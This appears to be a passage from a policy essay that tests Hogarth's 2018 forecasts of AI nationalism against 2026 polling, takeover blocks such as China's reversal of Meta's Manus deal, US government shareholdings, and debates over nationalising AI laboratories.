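The August figure also predates the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's warning about losing control of AI, so it may well have risen since. By November, it had not risen enough to put AI near the top of the list. Immigration was still first in September, at 44% (Ipsos, *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain*, 2026), and in October, at 40% (Ipsos, *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes*, 2026).

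Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) reported that immigration and inflation tied for first place in November with 37% each, followed by the economy (31%), defence and foreign affairs (18%) and the health service (17%). AI was outside the top five, so no more than 17% of people can have named it, and the true figure was probably much lower. Concern about inflation rose seven points in a month, and 16 points among Labour supporters. The index evidently responds quickly to public alarm, so similar alarm about AI would probably have been visible.

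Concerns other than AI also rank highest in the official survey. In October 2026, 90% of adults in Great Britain considered the cost of living an important issue, 79% the health service and 71% the economy (Office for National Statistics (ONS), 2026). These percentages are much higher than those from Ipsos because people in the ONS survey can pick as many issues as they like from a list.

For decades, Gallup has asked Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. Throughout 2025, the most common answers were poor political leadership, immigration and the economy, and very few people named AI or technology. These results are weaker evidence than the British polling because they predate the AI incidents of summer and autumn 2026.

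The results are very different when pollsters ask directly about AI. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over, in which 48% said they would rather avoid AI, 41% were afraid of it and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 85% of people in Britain wanted products and services to disclose their use of AI, compared with 80% across 32 countries.

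These results are consistent with the Issues Index, because someone can be afraid of AI and still worry more about the price of food. Hogarth's prediction is about how AI ranks against other policy areas, so the open question tests it better than direct questions do. The open question measures whether people raise AI themselves, rather than what they think once an interviewer has raised it.

This evidence largely measures voters' priorities, which can differ from the government's. Only 11% of people named defence in August, weeks after the government had found another £15 billion for it. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI although there was no sign that voters were demanding one. Ministers often know about dangers that the public has not noticed, and they can find it easier to act on an issue when few voters have strong views about it.

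But moving billions of pounds from help with energy bills or from hospitals to AI would be very difficult politically while so few voters considered AI the country's main problem. The October Budget provided immediate help with household bills and a far smaller sum for AI, which was much closer to the public's ranking of priorities than to Hogarth's.

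## Takeovers, state shareholdings and the nationalisation of AI companies

Blocking a takeover costs a government almost nothing, so a small AI budget does not rule out heavy intervention. Hogarth's list of nine policies ended with the most forceful: blocking foreign takeovers, investment and partnerships, and finally nationalisation. He forecast a lot more activity of this kind. Governments have since used the first three policies against technology companies, but none has nationalised a leading AI laboratory.

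### Blocked and reversed takeovers

The closest match to Hogarth's forecast comes from China. His one example of what to expect was governments blocking or even reversing takeovers of AI startups, and in 2026 China ordered Meta to reverse its takeover of Manus. Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta completed the purchase in late December 2025 for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Within two weeks China's commerce ministry had promised to look into the deal. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported that in March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

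On 27 April China's top planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Manus resumed independent operation in August, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal. The law firm O'Melveny read the order as a sign that a company cannot escape Chinese review by moving its headquarters if its technology, founders or research still have ties to China. Hogarth had imagined a government protecting a company based in its own capital, whereas China asserted authority over one that had already left the country.

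Britain gave itself similar powers in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. Anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must tell the government first. Ministers can attach conditions to a deal, block it, or unwind it after completion. They first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing machine-vision technology to a Chinese company. That deal was closer to a partnership, the eighth item on Hogarth's list, than to a takeover. Four months later they ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip plant it had taken over in 2021.

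Two months after Hogarth's essay appeared, the US Congress let the committee that screens foreign takeovers also review minority investments in companies with sensitive technology. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the committee had made a Saudi fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian startup designing AI chips. Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies, a measure not on Hogarth's list.

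These controls are selective. The US government has let state funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. American policy aims mainly to keep technology away from China, which is a narrower kind of AI nationalism than a general effort to keep AI companies American-owned.

### DeepMind and the other British companies

Hogarth was most concerned about the takeover of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He thought Google had been an excellent owner, and estimated that DeepMind would otherwise have had to raise nearly half a billion dollars by 2018 to do the same work. But he still asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale and whether it should buy DeepMind back, and wondered if the price would be $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion. He thought neither main party was likely to try, because Conservative MPs answered him by citing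 British Leyland, the carmaker remembered as a failure of state ownership, and Labour's leaders were more interested in railways.

No British government is known to have tried to buy DeepMind back, and Google has increased its control over the company. According to The Wall Street Journal, DeepMind spent years asking for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 Google merged it with its own research group, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis still runs the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, from London, and it builds Google's Gemini models. In 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

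Hogarth was right about how important DeepMind would be, but it is less clear that Britain would have gained from keeping it independent. An independent DeepMind would have had to pay for computing that now costs its rivals tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than Britain has ever budgeted for AI. DeepMind might have had to sell itself to another American company or fall behind.

Hogarth also named several British companies that were still independent in 2018 and asked what the government would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent made them a multi-billion-dollar offer.

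| Company | Business | What happened to it | Did the government stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | AI chips | SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought it in July 2024 | No |
| Darktrace | Cyber security | Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, bought it in October 2024 for $5.3 billion | No |
| BenevolentAI | Drug discovery | It listed in Amsterdam in 2022, then merged into a private Luxembourg company in 2025 | No |
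| Prowler | Decision-making software | It became Secondmind in 2020 and appears to be independent still | No sale to stop |

The government could have blocked the sales of Graphcore and Darktrace but let both go through. Graphcore, a chip designer, was struggling by then, and SoftBank reportedly bought it for about $600 million, less than a quarter of investors' 2020 valuation. If the government had blocked that sale, Graphcore might have gone bankrupt rather than stayed independent. Darktrace was healthy, so its sale is a clearer case of the government choosing not to act.

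The 2021 Act lets ministers intervene to protect national security, which neither an American nor a Japanese buyer obviously threatened. It does not let them intervene just to keep a promising company British, so it falls well short of the "AI Patriotism" Hogarth wanted.

British ministers intervened in the sale of Arm, the chip designer that Hogarth held up as a model for British technology. SoftBank, which owned Arm, agreed in 2020 to sell it to Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips. The British government ordered an investigation on national security grounds, American regulators sued to stop the sale, and the two companies abandoned the deal in February 2022. SoftBank then listed Arm's shares in New York, although British ministers had lobbied for London.

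### The antitrust forecast

Hogarth was wrong to expect that rivalry with China would keep the United States from taking antitrust action against Google or Amazon. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and over its advertising technology in January 2023. Judges have since found that Google broke the law in both cases. The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023.

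Hogarth's forecast was wrong, even though he wrote "for now" and the first lawsuit came more than two years later. Rivalry with China had grown in the meantime, which by his reasoning should have protected the companies even more.

His reasoning looks a little better on penalties. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, because a forced sale might have unintended effects on the industry. That September the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition. Both decisions spared a domestic champion some damage, though neither was made mainly because of China.

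### Governments as shareholders

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted roughly $11 billion of subsidies and grants into a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. Intel's board apparently felt it had little choice. According to board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a government lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also received advice that refusing would have consequences.

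Other deals followed, and by July 2026 the government had put about $26.7 billion into 30 of them (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). By December it held shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These range from Intel to small mining firms, so most of the total is weak evidence about AI policy. The deals do show that state shareholding has become a normal tool of government in America, where it was once rare outside a financial crisis.

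A government stake in Nvidia would be better evidence for Hogarth's prediction than the Intel deal, which was partly a rescue. Nvidia does not need the money, so buying into it would mean that the government wanted a share of a domestic champion for its own sake. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, ruled out a stake in 2025 for that reason. By December 2026 Trump was musing about one in public, and senior officials had told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously.

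The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to how much control it brings. The American government took no seat on Intel's board. In China, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Hogarth had mentioned talk of such "special management shares" in 2018. The Chinese arrangement gives the state more influence for far less money, though neither arrangement is nationalisation.

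### The argument over nationalisation

The best-known forecast of a state takeover is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. His main argument was that if AI was about to give one country a decisive military advantage, a startup could not protect it from Chinese spies, and no government would leave decisions about such a weapon to a company's chief executive. He thought the government's relationship with AI companies might be more like the Pentagon's with private defence contractors than outright state ownership.

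Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. His argument resembles Hogarth's comparison with the Manhattan Project and has the same main weakness. The government had to start from nothing in 1941 because no company was building an atomic bomb, whereas today's AI companies already have the staff, the computers and the models. A disruptive takeover could lose America the lead it was meant to protect.

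In June 2026 the debate moved from security to money. Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and described the idea as a partnership with the American public (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that the remarks surprised some of the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first pitched a scheme for donating shares to the government in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), while Anthropic was not in talks about giving up any.

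OpenAI's proposed donation was a 5% stake in the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes a valuation of about $42.6 billion for the stake, more than the government had put into all 30 of its deals by July. Techdirt saw the donation as a payment to stop Trump from attacking the company. The talks were still "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and there is no sign that a deal followed.

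Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much, through a one-time tax of 50% on the leading AI companies, payable in shares. Gizmodo explained that the government would also get voting control and board seats, so that it could block decisions that would harm the public. That would amount to nationalisation, since the state would have a large stake and control. The socialist magazine Jacobin wanted to go further still. Its *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their products will wreck millions of livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

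Sanders's plan faces a legal obstacle as well as a political one. The American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* put half the equity of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion, roughly half of what the federal government collects in a year. Sanders avoids this cost by calling the transfer a tax, but the companies would certainly challenge that in court.

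The price of a takeover would be less of a problem if the companies failed. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders responded to the senator's plan by proposing an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would build and run their own models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026). Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued that the companies may never make lasting profits, because frontier models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and compete with free alternatives that are nearly as good. If the companies collapse, they argued, the government should run their research as national laboratories and their data centres like water or electricity utilities.

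This is a reasonable plan for a collapse, since a service can be valuable to the public without being profitable. But Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels, which could drive many of them to Google or a foreign laboratory. Those researchers are a large part of what the government would be trying to save. The collapse has not happened. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever, and by 4 December they were trading about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

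In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalisation without waiting for a collapse. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says a few very rich owners should not control it. Outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether warnings of human extinction are sincere or a way of attracting investors. Ackerman thinks the public has good reason to distrust the owners in either case. But state ownership would not necessarily let the public see more, because a laboratory run by the military or the intelligence agencies, of the kind Aschenbrenner's argument implies, could easily be more secretive than OpenAI is now.

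Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of these schemes. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition is how an industry discovers which ideas work, and that if the state part-owned AI companies, officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He applies this argument to small stakes as well as full ownership, and would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

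That is a good answer to Trump and Bernie Sanders, because taxes can share out AI's profits without making the government a shareholder. It also avoids the conflict of interest Axios pointed out, in which a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether the company releases a model. Thierer's case is weaker against people who fear AI itself, because they think competition pushes companies to take risks and so see little reason to preserve it.

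### Control without ownership

While this argument went on, the American government was already trying to direct AI companies it did not own. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without certain safeguards, and in February 2026 Trump responded by barring federal agencies from using the company's technology, according to Tech Times. Officials had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, but Anthropic kept control of its models.

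Later requests met less resistance. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld new models from Britain's AI Security Institute in September because the White House asked them to. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography. The companies' AI had found weaknesses in encryption, and they had reported these to the government themselves. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

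So far the government has relied on requests, contracts and threats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving it legal powers instead, with compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written by a leading company would protect it from competitors. The suspicion is fair, since smaller companies would find such rules harder to afford, but a power to block training would apply most to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

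These powers do not fulfil Hogarth's forecast about the measures at the bottom of his list. Those mostly protect a country's AI companies from foreigners, while the Pentagon and the National Security Agency were trying to restrain or direct American companies. Amodei's proposal fits best under regulation, which Hogarth placed second from the top as something governments already did often. Both the proposal and the requests support his broader claim that governments would not stay passive.

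Such powers probably make nationalisation less likely. A government that can test models, keep them from foreigners and stop dangerous training has most of what it would want from ownership, without finding trillions of dollars or managing researchers who might quit. The United States has bought its fighter jets from private companies for decades on much the same basis. A state can also gain considerable control over a company without buying it. In April 2025, the British Parliament gave ministers the power to direct British Steel while a Chinese company still owned it.

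The main exception would be an emergency in which a company refused an order or was about to go bankrupt. Anthropic's refusal in February was over the terms of a contract, and the government could use other suppliers. It could not do so if only one company had a model that the military considered essential.
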